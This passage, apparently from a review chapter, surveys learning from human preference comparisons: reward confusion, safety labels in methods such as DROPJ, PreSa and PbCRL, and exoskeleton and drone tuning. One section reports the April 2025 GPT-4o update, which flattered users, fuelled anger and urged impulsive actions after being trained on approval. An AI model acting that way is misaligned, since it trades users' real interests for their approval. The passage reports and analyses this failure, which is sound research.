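More data can fix this problem only if it is the right kind. Thousands more clips from the front would change little, but a few clips of a spoon behind someone's head might be enough. Repeating the training loop tends to supply such clips, as it did for the Pong player that never tried to score. Tien and colleagues collected their comparisons in advance, so their results apply most directly to learning from stored records, as is usual in medicine. When they also penalised the policy for straying from the training data, it performed worse. Sim-OPRL's penalties could miss a shortcut for the same reason they can miss hidden confounding.

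*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) separates this failure from *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system pursues a goal that coincided with the real one during training. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always on the right during training, and programs learned to run right instead of fetching the coin. Tien and colleagues note that this can happen even with a perfect reward, so fixing the reward model wouldn't rule it out.

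### Approval in place of quality

A rater's approval can be a poor measure of what the system should do, even when she sees everything and the reward model predicts her answers well. OpenAI ran into this problem when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

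OpenAI had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited flattery. It describes this explanation as an early assessment, and it published no experiment that separates the effect of the buttons from the rest of the update.

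Automated evaluations of the new version looked good, and a small group of users seemed to like it in a trial. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests before release measured flattery specifically. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' concerns and released the new version, which it later called the wrong decision. It changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

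Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had released "a model that so clearly has different goals than they want for it", since OpenAI's published guidelines had a section against flattery. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone may give an answer a thumbs-up today and regret following it next month, after the rating has entered the data.

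A thumbs-up rates a single answer, so the GPT‑4o case isn't a direct test of comparisons. But comparisons have the same weakness, because a user who likes agreement can just as easily choose the more agreeable of two answers. More feedback would only have measured users' approval more precisely, and ChatGPT already had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

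## Adding safety information to comparisons

When a person picks the faster of two robot trips, her answer doesn't show whether she thought both were safe or that the extra speed was worth some danger. The simplest remedy is to ask her about safety as well. Some researchers ask for the reason behind each choice, some ask for a separate safety judgment on each option, and others try to infer what counts as dangerous from many people's choices.

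Several of these methods aim at a *safety constraint*, which is a limit that behaviour must stay within, however much reward breaking it would bring. An ordinary reward model can't guarantee this because it adds up the rewards for all the steps, so enough good steps can outweigh a dangerous one.

### Asking for the reason

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) tested a four-step method called DROPJ on a video game in which a car should cover as much of a winding track as possible without driving on the grass.

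1. A program fits a learned simulator to recordings of past driving. The researchers made 600 recordings by playing the game, mostly carefully but with some unsafe driving, so that the simulator could also predict what happens on the grass.
2. A person drives inside the simulator with the arrow keys for about five minutes and goes onto the grass on purpose.
3. The program cuts short clips out of those drives and shows them in pairs. The person says whether each clip is safe. Only if both are safe does she choose the better one or call them equal. The program fits a reward model to the answers to 500 such questions.
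4. The car then drives in the real game by planning ahead. Every four steps, the program simulates 15 possible sequences of actions and carries out the start of the one with the highest predicted reward.

Driving in the simulator replaces ReQueST's search for useful clips, which would have kept a person waiting about four hours in this game.

The safety answers change the target $\mu$ in the cross-entropy loss. The basic method sets the target to 1 for any clip the person chose, while DROPJ uses 1 only for choices about safety.

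| The person's answers | Target for the first clip | Lead in total reward that matches the target |
|---|---|---|
| First clip safe, second unsafe | 1 | No finite lead is large enough |
| Both safe, first better | 0.75 | 1.1 |
| Both safe, equally good | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both unsafe | 0.5 | 0 |

The last column follows from the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss is smallest when the predicted probability equals the target, which happens when the first clip leads by

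$$R(A) - R(B) = \log \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}.$$

For a target of 0.75, the lead is $\log 3 \approx 1.1$. The lead grows without limit as the target approaches 1, so training keeps pushing the gap between safe and unsafe clips wider.

DROPJ therefore makes safety more important by giving less weight to everything else. The researchers, rather than the person, decided how much less by choosing the value of 0.75. They also offer a proof that the reward model will prioritise safety. When the model still gives both clips an even chance, the training signal has a strength of 0.5 for an answer about safety and 0.25 for an answer about better driving. This explains why the car should become more careful, but it doesn't limit how often the car can leave the road.

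### What the reasons achieved

Comparisons without reasons led to better driving than labelling single moments as good, neutral or unsafe, but had no clear advantage in safety. With reasons added, the car spent less time on the grass than with comparisons that forced a choice (p = 0.0036) or allowed ties (p = 0.0215). The car trained with reasons slowed down for bends that the other versions often took too fast.

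This caution reduced the car's return, which is its score under the game's own rules. The return was significantly lower than with comparisons that allowed ties (p = 0.0058), but not significantly lower than with forced choices (p = 0.1624). Giving reasons took little effort, since the average time per question rose only from 7.1 seconds with forced choices to 7.9 seconds with DROPJ.

The p-values come from ten test drives with the best model from each method. They are evidence that these models drove differently, but they don't measure how much the result depends on who answered the questions. One person gave the main set of answers. A second person then answered all of DROPJ's questions, and the car trained on those answers stayed off the grass completely. That is a good sign, but the answers came from only two people.

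The two people rarely contradicted each other about safety. When both answered a question about a pair with at least one unsafe clip, they disagreed 2% of the time, compared with 23% when both clips were safe. However, both skipped 172 of the 600 questions, partly because the simulator had produced faulty images. In another 32 pairs with an unsafe clip, one person answered and the other skipped. Counting those as disagreements would raise the 2% figure to about 12%.

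Mistakes about safety did far more damage than other mistakes. When Kazantzidis and colleagues altered 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, DROPJ's car drove only somewhat worse. When they altered answers about unsafe clips instead, the car tolerated error rates of up to 10% to some extent, but became unsafe above 15%. It's easy to see whether a car is on the grass, but two doctors could well disagree more than 15% of the time about whether a course of treatment was unsafe.

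A harder version of the game added potholes and other cars, and the person named the most serious problem in each pair. Each kind of problem had its own target, so the researchers could adjust how much each one mattered. When the game had potholes but no other cars, lowering the target for potholes from 1 to 0.95 led to a car that almost never left the road but hit more potholes.

Once there were other cars, reserving the highest target for safety no longer made the car safer overall. It hit fewer cars but drove over more grass and potholes. The researchers' explanation is that people had also been marking down clips in which the car was heading towards an obstacle but hadn't reached it yet. These judgments counted as ordinary preferences, so giving those less weight also removed some of the warning about obstacles ahead. When the researchers gave collisions slightly less weight, the car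 also hit more potholes, because collisions pushed it into them.

DROPJ's rule that two unsafe clips are equally bad is a bigger problem for medicine. The rule applies even if one car touches the kerb and the other drives far across the grass. The person also skips any pair in which one car is returning to the road while the other is leaving it, so the reward model gets little information about how to recover from danger. That hardly matters in a game where the car starts on the road. But a patient with sepsis is in danger from the start, so a doctor might have to call most clips unsafe.

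DROPJ also loses one advantage of comparisons, because someone still has to drive in the simulator. Driving with the arrow keys is easy here, but steering a simulated robot arm could be as awkward as steering a real one.

### A separate label for safety

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2024, separated helpfulness from safety in training language models. As Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, describe it, people compare answers for each quality and also label each answer as safe or unsafe. A program fits a reward model to the judgements of helpfulness and a *cost model*, which scores harm, to the judgements of safety. It then looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

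$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[\text{total reward}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\text{total cost}] \le d.$$

A common way to solve such a problem is to subtract $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward. The number $\lambda$, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, sets how heavily harm counts against reward. The program raises $\lambda$ while the policy's average cost is above the limit $d$ and lowers it when the average is below $d$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, so a policy can stay within the limit and still occasionally cause a disaster.

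Gong and colleagues argue that this approach works less well for robots. A language model's answer can count as a single decision, while a robot makes many in a row, so errors in the learned reward and cost models build up. Their method, PreSa, learns a policy directly from stored segments of behavior without fitting either model. People say which of two segments does the task better and label each one as safe or unsafe. They don't have to compare how harmful the two are, as they do in Safe RLHF.

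PreSa first trains a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to imitate the records. It then gives each segment the score

$$\psi(\sigma) = \beta \sum_t \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $\beta$ is a constant. The score is high if the new policy $\pi$ is more likely than the reference policy to take the actions in that segment. Training pushes the preferred segment's score above the other one's. It also pushes safe segments above the average score and unsafe segments below it, and uses a Lagrange multiplier to balance the two aims.

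The program turns each segment's distance from the average into a probability that the policy has classified it correctly. Gong and colleagues first call a policy safe if this probability reaches a chosen level, such as 0.95, for every segment. In training, however, they require only the average probability across segments to reach that level. A policy could therefore badly misclassify a few dangerous segments if it did well on the rest.

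In the main experiments, a program generated the answers from known rewards and costs. PreSa's average cost was below the limit in 31 of 38 simulated tasks, compared with 11 for a version of Safe RLHF adapted to control tasks and 21 for a policy that imitated the safe segments. PreSa sometimes exceeded the limit by a wide margin, and one hopping robot's cost was almost six times the limit. Across the largest group of tasks, which had 21, its average cost was 1.23 times the limit. PreSa also tended to earn less reward than the adapted Safe RLHF.

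Gong and colleagues also tested whether a separate safety question helps when people give the answers. People watched two simulated driving tasks, crossing a junction and making a U-turn. In separate sessions, they judged which car did the task better, whether each drove safely, and which was better overall. One policy learned only from the overall preferences, while PreSa learned from the other two kinds of answer. Evaluators who didn't know which policy was driving called 85% of PreSa's drives safe, compared with 77% for the policy trained on overall preferences and 63% for the adapted Safe RLHF.

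This result favours asking about safety separately, but the difference between 85% and 77% is about five drives if each method had 60. A car that drives unsafely 15% of the time would also be unusable on a real road.

Another experiment by Gong and colleagues counts against treating any two unsafe clips as a tie. In eight simulated tasks, they removed every pair whose preferred clip was unsafe. The average reward fell from 0.41 to 0.05, and the cost rose from 0.81 to 1.77 times the limit. Having fewer pairs probably doesn't explain this, because training on only 500 unfiltered pairs gave a reward of 0.43 and a cost of 1.09 times the limit. The policy evidently still learns something useful from comparisons that involve unsafe behaviour.

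PreSa tolerated some wrong safety labels. In a test, it stayed within the limit on all four tasks when 10% of the labels were wrong. It exceeded the limit on one task at 20% and on two at 30%.

Gong and colleagues prove a bound on how well the safety results should carry over to new data. Let $\hat F$ be the average probability of classifying a segment correctly in the training data, and $F$ the same average over all segments of that kind. With probability at least $1-\tau$,

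$$|F - \hat F| \le 2\mathfrak{R}_N + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\tau)}{2N}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of labelled segments, and $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how easily the family of possible policies can fit random labels. With 20,000 segments and $\tau = 0.05$, the last term is about 0.01, but $\mathfrak{R}_N$ can be much larger for a neural network.

The proof assumes that the segments are independent, which is doubtful for clips cut from the same drive. More importantly, it covers only new segments from the same source as the records. Gong and colleagues present it as assurance that a policy will stay safe in use, but a policy's own actions lead it into situations that may look quite different from those in the records.

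### When a few disasters make up most of the harm

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, found that a cost model learned from comparisons can also underestimate the average cost, which the constraint limits, even if it ranks every trajectory correctly.

Suppose a delivery robot is allowed an average cost of at most 5 per trip. Nine of its trips have a cost of 1 each, and the tenth causes a chain of accidents with a cost of 60. The average is 6.9, so the robot is over the limit. Now suppose the cost model gives the bad trip a cost of 12 instead of 60. The model still ranks the trips correctly and scores only the bad one above 5, but the average it estimates is 2.1, so the robot appears safe.

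The Bradley-Terry formula does little to correct this, because comparisons measure large gaps poorly. Widening the gap between the bad trip and the others from 11 to 59 would barely reduce the loss. Li and colleagues argue that such rare, severe costs are normal in safety problems, because one accident often leads to others. For example, a robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to be in danger soon afterwards.

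Their method, PbCRL, uses comparisons of cost together with safe-or-unsafe labels. It shifts the learned costs so that the limit is at zero. In the standard version, the predicted probability that a person calls a trajectory unsafe is $\sigma(\hat C)$, where $\hat C$ is its learned cost and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. PbCRL changes this to

$$\sigma(\hat C - \delta),$$

where $\delta$ is a positive number that sets the width of a *dead zone* just above the limit. Training then pushes unsafe trajectories past the dead zone, not merely past the limit. For an unsafe trajectory with a learned cost of 2, setting $\delta$ to 1 increases the upward push from 0.12 to 0.27.

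The table shows the true average costs in three simulated navigation tasks, over five training runs each. The last column gives the results of a standard algorithm that had access to the true costs.

| Task | Limit | Standard Bradley-Terry | PbCRL | True costs known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 26.97 | 18.50 | 20.70 |
| Push | 35 | 41.85 | 34.86 | 36.17 |
| Button | 40 | 50.78 | 37.51 | 38.25 |

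PbCRL kept the average cost below the limit in all three tasks and in three simulated walking and running tasks. In Push, the average was only just below the limit, with a standard deviation of 3.13, so some runs probably exceeded it. RLSF, an earlier method, was much too cautious. In Button, its cost was only 4.26, but it barely did the task.

Li and colleagues prove that the dead zone raises the learned costs of unsafe trajectories, but not that it makes those costs accurate. The dead zone doesn't measure how bad each trajectory is, and a scratched wall and a crushed foot both get the label "unsafe". When Li and colleagues set $\delta$ to 2, the policy became too cautious.

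PbCRL also adjusts $\delta$ during training so that the predicted share of unsafe trajectories matches the labelled share. This adjustment wouldn't catch the error in the delivery robot example, where both shares are one in ten. Asking how severe each accident was might work better, similar to how Whitfill and Slocum asked how much people would pay for a better answer.

The method also needs fresh labels while the policy is learning. Li and colleagues tested a version that used only stored data on two tasks, and it exceeded the limit in both, with costs of 22.70 in Goal and 37.48 in Push. Getting fresh labels in a hospital would mean trying unfinished treatment policies, either on patients or in a learned simulator that has its own errors.

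Li and colleagues prove that PbCRL settles on a policy that no small change would improve. The proof assumes a smooth objective, a stable cost model and suitably chosen learning rates. It applies to the learned constraint, so it does not guarantee safety if the cost model is wrong. The method also assumes that people's feedback contains no mistakes, a limitation Li and colleagues acknowledge.

### Safety that a whole crowd agrees on

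People who want different things may still agree about what is dangerous. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, use this agreement to learn about safety without asking anyone about it. They assume that each person's reward has two parts, one for her own goals and one that everyone shares. The shared part is a penalty of $K$ for each unsafe step and zero otherwise.

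If the penalty is large enough, no personal goal can outweigh it. Suppose a trajectory has 20 steps, and each step is worth between −1 and 1 to a person's goals. Two trajectories can then differ by at most 40 on those goals, so a penalty above 40 makes her prefer any safe trajectory to any unsafe one. Lin and Brown prove that if this holds for everyone, a single reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons will also rank every safe trajectory above every unsafe one.

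This reward model also contains the crowd's personal goals, so adding it to the reward for a new task would add those goals too. Lin and Brown prove that if one group supplies a large enough share of the comparisons, the learned ranking becomes identical to that group's ranking. With 100 possible trajectories, a share above 66% is enough if every pair that people disagree about is separated by at least 50 others in the group's ranking. If some of those pairs are neighbours, the guarantee applies only above 99%.

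In one experiment, the majority wanted a simulated robot to stand still and supplied ten times as much data as the others. The reward model gave higher rewards to safe behaviour, but it also rewarded standing still too much. Adding it to the reward for a new task that required speed would have made the robot slower as well as safer.

Lin and Brown therefore reuse the crowd's behaviour instead of its reward. Their program groups the comparisons by person and learns a range of skills, each a policy that suits some of the people. A second policy then learns to combine these skills to maximise reward on the new task. Because everyone who shaped the skills avoided the same dangers, the combination should avoid them too. Lin and Brown report that this method greatly reduced safety costs in simulated control tasks and performed the tasks about as well as methods that knew the true safety costs.

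The argument depends on people agreeing, but people can agree and still be wrong. If every doctor in a hospital wrongly believes that a drug is dangerous for older patients, the learned skills will avoid it. If they all overlook a real danger, the skills may include it, and the second policy, which has no other information about safety, will use those skills whenever they help with the task.

The outcome could also be bad if only a few specialists recognise the danger. Their comparisons would contradict everyone else's, so the assumption of a shared penalty would be false, and a single reward model could follow the majority. Learning separate skills would preserve the specialists' more careful behaviour, but nothing would make the second policy choose it over a riskier skill that earned more reward. A hospital using this method would therefore need some other way to give expert warnings more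 weight.

### Taking over the controls

A person can also correct a system while it is acting, by stopping it or taking over. If she steers a delivery robot away from a patient, a program can treat her action as better than the robot's in that situation, much as if she had chosen it in a comparison. The moment she steps in also suggests where the danger began. Comparing two randomly chosen clips would rarely identify the better action or the start of the danger so precisely.

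This approach requires constant supervision during training, which Kazantzidis and colleagues consider too great a burden in most cases. In their car game, a standard reinforcement learning program spent about 50,000 steps on the grass before it learned to drive well, and a supervisor would have had to prevent or cut short every trip off the road.

A missing intervention is also hard to interpret, because the supervisor may approve of what the robot is doing or may have looked away. If she reacts a second late, the program may link her intervention to the wrong action. And she has to be able to control the robot, which comparisons were supposed to make unnecessary. This requirement matters less in medicine, but a doctor's correction shows only what she would have done, not how the patient would have responded to the dose she rejected.

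### How one "unacceptable" label restores the zero point

A safety label can supply the zero point that ordinary comparisons lack, because it judges a single option against a fixed standard. Li and colleagues treat the label as a comparison with an imaginary trajectory that is exactly at the limit of what is acceptable, and they give that trajectory a cost of zero. The same idea works for rewards. If a treatment has a total reward of $R$, the chance that a doctor calls it acceptable is

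$$P(\text{acceptable}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-R}}.$$

In the earlier example, the doctor's comparisons couldn't show whether two treatments were worth 2 and 0 or −10 and −12. The chance that she calls the better one unacceptable is about 12% if it is worth 2 and almost 100% if it is worth −10. If she does call it unacceptable, the odds that it is worth −10 rather than 2 therefore rise about eightfold. If she calls it acceptable instead, the odds that it is worth 2 rise about 19,000-fold.

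One label gives information about all the other treatments, since the comparisons have already estimated the gaps between them. It doesn't locate the zero exactly, because an "unacceptable" treatment could be just below zero or far below it. The most useful treatments to label next are therefore the worst one that the doctor might accept and the best one that she might refuse.

The training method also has to preserve this safety information. DROPJ collects a safety label for each clip but then converts the labels into comparisons, so a pair of unsafe clips gets the same target, 0.5, as a pair of equally good safe ones. PreSa sets its threshold at the average score of the recorded segments, so the threshold may move if the records contain more dangerous behaviour. Li and colleagues keep the threshold at the border between safe and unsafe, which a system needs to be able to reject every option.

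## Robots and wearable devices tuned by their users

Powered exoskeletons, motorised frames that move or assist the wearer's legs, are some of the clearest cases of real people teaching a machine by comparison. Nobody has a formula for wearers' comfort, so a simulated teacher couldn't make the comparisons for them.

Tuning an exoskeleton is also a much smaller task than teaching a robot from scratch. The exoskeleton can already walk, so users' comparisons are needed only to choose its settings, such as step length. The learned score applies to a whole *gait*, or way of walking, rather than to single moments. This helps explain why a few dozen answers can be enough, when a simulated backflip took 900.

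### How CoSpar chooses the next gait

*Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoSpar, an algorithm that adapts the Atalante exoskeleton to its wearer. Atalante has 12 motorised joints and is meant for people with impaired mobility. Because the exoskeleton does the work of walking, the researchers learned nothing about wearers' preferences from measuring their energy use.

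In the main experiment, each wearer searched for a comfortable step length among 15 values between 8 and 18 centimetres.

1. Engineers compute a stable gait for every step length in advance. The program can choose only from this library.
2. The program estimates how comfortable each gait is and how uncertain that estimate is. It assumes that similar step lengths feel similar, so an answer about 12 centimetres also tells it something about 13.
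3. From all the comfort curves that fit the answers so far, it draws one at random and picks the gait that scores highest on that curve.
4. The wearer walks with this gait until she is ready to judge it, then says whether she prefers it to the previous one. She can also say that she has no preference.
5. She may ask for a longer or shorter step. The program records the gait she asked for as better than the one she just tried, although she hasn't walked with it yet.
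6. The program updates its estimates and returns to step 3.

The random draw in step 3 makes the program try gaits whose comfort is still uncertain. Suppose it estimates the comfort of a short step at 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the comfort of a long step at 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the two uncertainties are independent and follow bell curves, the long step will score higher in about 35% of draws. Once the wearer has tried the long step a few times, the uncertainty shrinks and the program mostly picks whichever step she likes better.

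To update its estimates, CoSpar uses a close relative of the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that a wearer's impression of a gait is its true comfort $f$ plus a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, so

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{f(A)-f(B)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below $x$. If gait $A$ is better than gait $B$ by exactly $\sigma$, she will prefer it about 76% of the time.

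Having wearers compare each gait with the previous one reduces the walking needed. Twenty gaits provide up to 19 comparisons, whereas separate pairs would provide only 10. The program could also have used comparisons with earlier gaits, but wearers had trouble remembering more than two at once.

Three able-bodied people each tried 20 gaits. They then walked with the gaits the program had scored highest, middle and lowest, in random order and without knowing which was which. All three ranked the gaits as the program had predicted. Random rankings would match all three predictions only one time in 216, though telling the best predicted gait from the worst is a fairly easy test. One of the three also tuned two settings at a time, with similar success.

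### Six settings, one line at a time

A gait has many settings besides step length. Six settings with ten values each give a million combinations, and CoSpar would have to update its estimates for all of them after every answer.

Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) solved this with LineCoSpar, a program described in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*. In each round, the program takes the gait it rates highest and draws a line through it in a random direction. Moving along the line might make the steps longer, quicker and slightly wider at once. The program then updates its estimates only for points on that line and for gaits the wearer has already tried or asked for. With ten points on each line, it would never have to update estimates for more than 68 gaits in any round of a 30-round session.

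Six able-bodied volunteers who had never used an exoskeleton each spent about an hour trying 30 gaits, after an hour of preparation. The gaits varied in step length, duration, width and height, and in how far the pelvis tilted sideways and forwards. Each person then compared the program's final choice with four random gaits, without knowing that this test had begun.

| Height of wearer | Step length of the final gait | Random gaits it beat |
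|---|---|---|
| 185 cm | 8.4 cm | 3 of 4 |
| 180 cm | 12.7 cm | 1 of 4 |
| 167 cm | 13.6 cm | 4 of 4 |
| 166 cm | 17.7 cm | 4 of 4 |
| 164 cm | 13.7 cm | 4 of 4 |
| 163 cm | 16.1 cm | 4 of 4 |

The final gaits won 20 of their 24 comparisons with random gaits, so the program had clearly learned something. But they weren't necessarily the best gaits, since one better than 80% of the alternatives would win all four of its comparisons about 41% of the time.

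The two tallest people ended up with the shortest steps, and only their gaits lost to random ones. Tall people may prefer short steps in this machine, or the search may not yet have found what suited them. Picking one gait out of a million takes about 20 bits of information, and if one answer in ten is wrong, 29 comparisons provide at most about 15. The wearers' suggestions add more, though, and the search probably needs fewer than 20 bits because many neighbouring gaits are likely to feel the same.

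Tucker and colleagues also looked for a formula that could replace the questions. One formula, which favours dynamic walking, predicted every preference of two wearers but only one in eight of a third wearer's. An opposing formula, which favours keeping the body's weight over the feet, predicted all of the third wearer's preferences. If a designer had used either formula for everyone, at least one wearer would have found the walk unpleasant.

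### Steering away from gaits that feel unsafe

CoSpar and LineCoSpar look for the best gait, so they learn little about the bad ones. In *ROIAL*, Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020) instead tried to map a wearer's comfort across all gaits except those she couldn't tolerate. After each walk, the wearer labelled the gait as very bad, bad, neutral or good, and could compare it with the previous one. "Very bad" meant she felt unsafe, or so uncomfortable that she never wanted to repeat the gait.

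The program continues to consider a gait only if

$$\hat f + \lambda s > b,$$

where $\hat f$ is its estimated comfort, $s$ is the uncertainty of that estimate and $b$ is the border between "very bad" and "bad". The number $\lambda$ sets how much risk the program takes. Suppose the border is at 0 and a gait has an estimated comfort of −0.2 with an uncertainty of 0.5. With $\lambda = 0.45$, the left side is 0.025 and the wearer may have to try the gait. With $\lambda = -0.45$, it is −0.425 and the program leaves the gait out.

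In simulations with the cautious value of −0.45, the program tried fewer very bad gaits and predicted comfort in the remaining range about as well as when it could try any gait. Yet the experiment with people used the optimistic value of 0.45. Li and colleagues argue that an occasional bad gait is tolerable here, whereas most research on safe exploration treats an unsafe action as catastrophic. Their argument is reasonable for healthy volunteers using gaits designed to be stable, but less so for a frail patient.

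Three non-disabled people each tried 40 of 1,750 possible gaits. In the last ten trials, most predicted labels were within one category of the wearer's own. The program left out gaits that it predicted would be very bad, so this test couldn't show how many of them the wearer would have found acceptable. The program also had to learn which gaits felt unsafe from people who had just tried them. Comfort labels can therefore prevent similar bad experiences only after a first one, which has to be mild enough to be harmless.

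### Twelve questions or a thumbstick

Lighter exoskeletons assist people who can walk by themselves. In *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025) had eight healthy people compare patterns of assistance from a hip exoskeleton called eWalk. Six numbers describe each pattern: how strongly the motors push when the hip bends and when it straightens, when each push peaks, and how long each push takes to build up.

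Each person made 12 comparisons between assistance patterns while walking on a treadmill. For each comparison, they felt one pattern for 20 seconds, walked without assistance for 5 seconds and then felt the other pattern for 20 seconds, so the comparisons themselves took nine minutes. The researchers had limited the peak force in advance to keep every pattern comfortable.

After a rest, the participants compared their preferred pattern with altered versions. Most consistently chose the original, but four of the eight did not when the researchers altered how long the push took to build up. The researchers had changed this time by 7% of a stride, within a permitted range of only 10%. Ramella and colleagues suggest that people care less about the build-up once the strength and timing of the peak are right. If so, half the participants had no strong preference for a particular build-up time.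 These comparisons don't show whether participants would have chosen the same pattern a week later.

The reward was a weighted sum of the six numbers, so more force is always better or always worse, and the model can't represent someone who likes medium force best. All eight people ended up with an early peak when the hip straightened, near the lower end of the permitted range. They may have liked an early push, as people in other studies did, or they may have wanted one even earlier than the range allowed. CoSpar's flexible comfort curve can represent a preference for a middle setting, but it can't show whether someone would prefer a setting outside the permitted range.

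People may not need to make comparisons if they can adjust a device themselves and feel the effect. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 11 healthy people used a thumbstick remote to adjust four timings of a hip exoskeleton as they walked. They took 10.9 minutes on average to settle on a setting. With that setting, they used 16.6% less energy than when they wore the exoskeleton and it provided no assistance.

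These two studies don't show that either method is better, because the devices and the settings differed. The thumbstick lets people explore in any direction, but in 97.5% of cases they changed only one timing at a time. They could therefore miss a combination that feels good only when two timings change together. LineCoSpar can find such combinations by searching along slanted lines.

The thumbstick study also shows that comfort, effort and control don't always change together. Changing any of the timings users chose by up to 8% of a stride made no significant difference to the energy they saved, so their preferred timings weren't a narrow optimum for effort. Although users had chosen the assistance themselves, their average sense of control over their movements fell from 0.80 without it to 0.49 with it, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

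### From healthy volunteers to patients

All the exoskeleton wearers described so far could walk unaided. Researchers at Caltech later used their preference-based method with two people who had complete motor paraplegia, meaning they couldn't voluntarily move their legs. The method can therefore be used with the patients it was meant for, but two people are too few to show how reliably it works or how much patients' preferences differ from those of healthy volunteers.

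There are good reasons to expect paralysed wearers to differ from healthy volunteers. Muijzer-Witteveen, Sibum and colleagues (2018), in *Questionnaire results of user experiences with wearable exoskeletons*, point out that people with a complete spinal cord injury lack sensation as well as movement below the injury. They have less information about their posture, which makes it hard to balance in an exoskeleton. A healthy volunteer can feel a foot landing awkwardly, while a paralysed wearer may notice only that her upper body has tilted.

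Patients may also tire before they have answered enough questions. *Effects of high-intensity gait training with and without soft robotic exosuits*, a small trial with stroke survivors, avoided a long search by testing at most four fixed settings. The researchers chose among them by measuring how strongly the affected leg pushed the person forwards. This requires equipment, but it measures what the therapy was supposed to improve, and the patient doesn't have to remember how the last setting felt.

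### Judging a robot from outside

People have also used comparisons to tune robots that nobody wears. In *POLAR (2022)*, people watched a two-legged robot walk and said which of two attempts was better. The paper also describes a similar procedure for a powered artificial leg. People's answers changed the limits that a program used to compute new gaits, so the search wasn't confined to a fixed library of gaits. The aim was stable, efficient and natural-looking walking, though a person watching a robot can see whether it staggers but not how much electricity it uses.

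Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, trained a whole flight policy from comparisons. The drone had to fly continuous powerloops, which are repeated vertical loops. The policy learned in a simulator, where crashes did no damage, and then flew a real 220-gram drone without further training.

Their method, REC, trains five reward models and takes their disagreement into account. If the models give two clips average totals of $m_A$ and $m_B$, with uncertainties $s_A$ and $s_B$, the predicted chance that $A$ wins is

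$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_A-m_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right).$$

A lead of 2 gives a probability of 92% when both uncertainties are 1, but only 64% when both are 4. REC also adds a random bonus to the reward wherever the models disagree, which encourages the drone to try unfamiliar manoeuvres. Before each round of fitting, REC resets the model that predicted the newest answers worst.

The table shows the effect of each addition when a program answered 1,000 comparisons using a hand-written reward. Each score is the average of the best results from three training runs, with its standard deviation.

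| Training method | Score under the hand-written reward |
|---|---|
| Trained directly on the hand-written reward | 432.4 ± 190.8 |
| Standard preference method | 238.9 ± 157.5 |
| With uncertainty in the formula | 281.0 ± 187.4 |
| With the bonus as well | 153.9 ± 174.2 |
| With resetting as well (REC) | 382.4 ± 80.8 |

REC reached 88.4% of the reference score, compared with 55.2% for the standard method. These figures don't measure how well either method learns from people, because no human gave any of the answers. With three runs and large standard deviations, REC's advantage could be partly luck. Merk and colleagues list the bonus among the most helpful additions, but on the drone it nearly halved the score until they added resetting.

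In a separate experiment, one human annotator looked at 1,064 pairs of simulated clips and gave 1,000 usable answers. Labelling and training took 4 hours and 43 minutes in total. Excluding ties, the answers matched the hand-written reward in 561 of 924 cases, or 60.7%. Agreement by chance would have been about 50%, given how often the annotator and the reward each favoured the first clip.

The annotator had written that reward, so the mismatch wasn't due to a misunderstanding of the task. Merk and colleagues conclude that the formula missed things an observer values, such as smoothness, timing and the overall look of a manoeuvre. That is probably part of the explanation, but with only one annotator, the study can't show how much of the mismatch came from a poor formula and how much from inconsistent answers. The program also chose some of the pairs because its reward models disagreed about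 them, and agreement might well have been higher on easier pairs.

An earlier version of *Learning Real-World Acrobatic Flight from Human Preferences* describes the annotators' preferences as stylistic, so they were not judgments of safety. The annotators could see the drone's path but not how fast it was rotating or how much energy it was using, and their view depended on the camera angle.

The human-trained policy flew the loops on the real drone, as did the policies trained with the hand-written reward and with the standard preference method, so the successful transfer isn't evidence that REC was better. More interestingly, the researchers also taught the drone a vertical figure of eight from human comparisons alone, without changing any of the training settings. Human judgement may be the right way to evaluate a manoeuvre whose whole purpose is to look good.

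Physical experiments of this kind are still rare. Merk and colleagues mention two attempts to reduce the number of questions by starting from existing knowledge. One reused preference models from earlier tasks on robot arms, and the other used a large language model to supply promising candidates for the expressive movements of a four-legged robot. Both use comparisons to adapt a system that already has some information about the task, much as users do with an exoskeleton that can already walk.

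### What comfort leaves out

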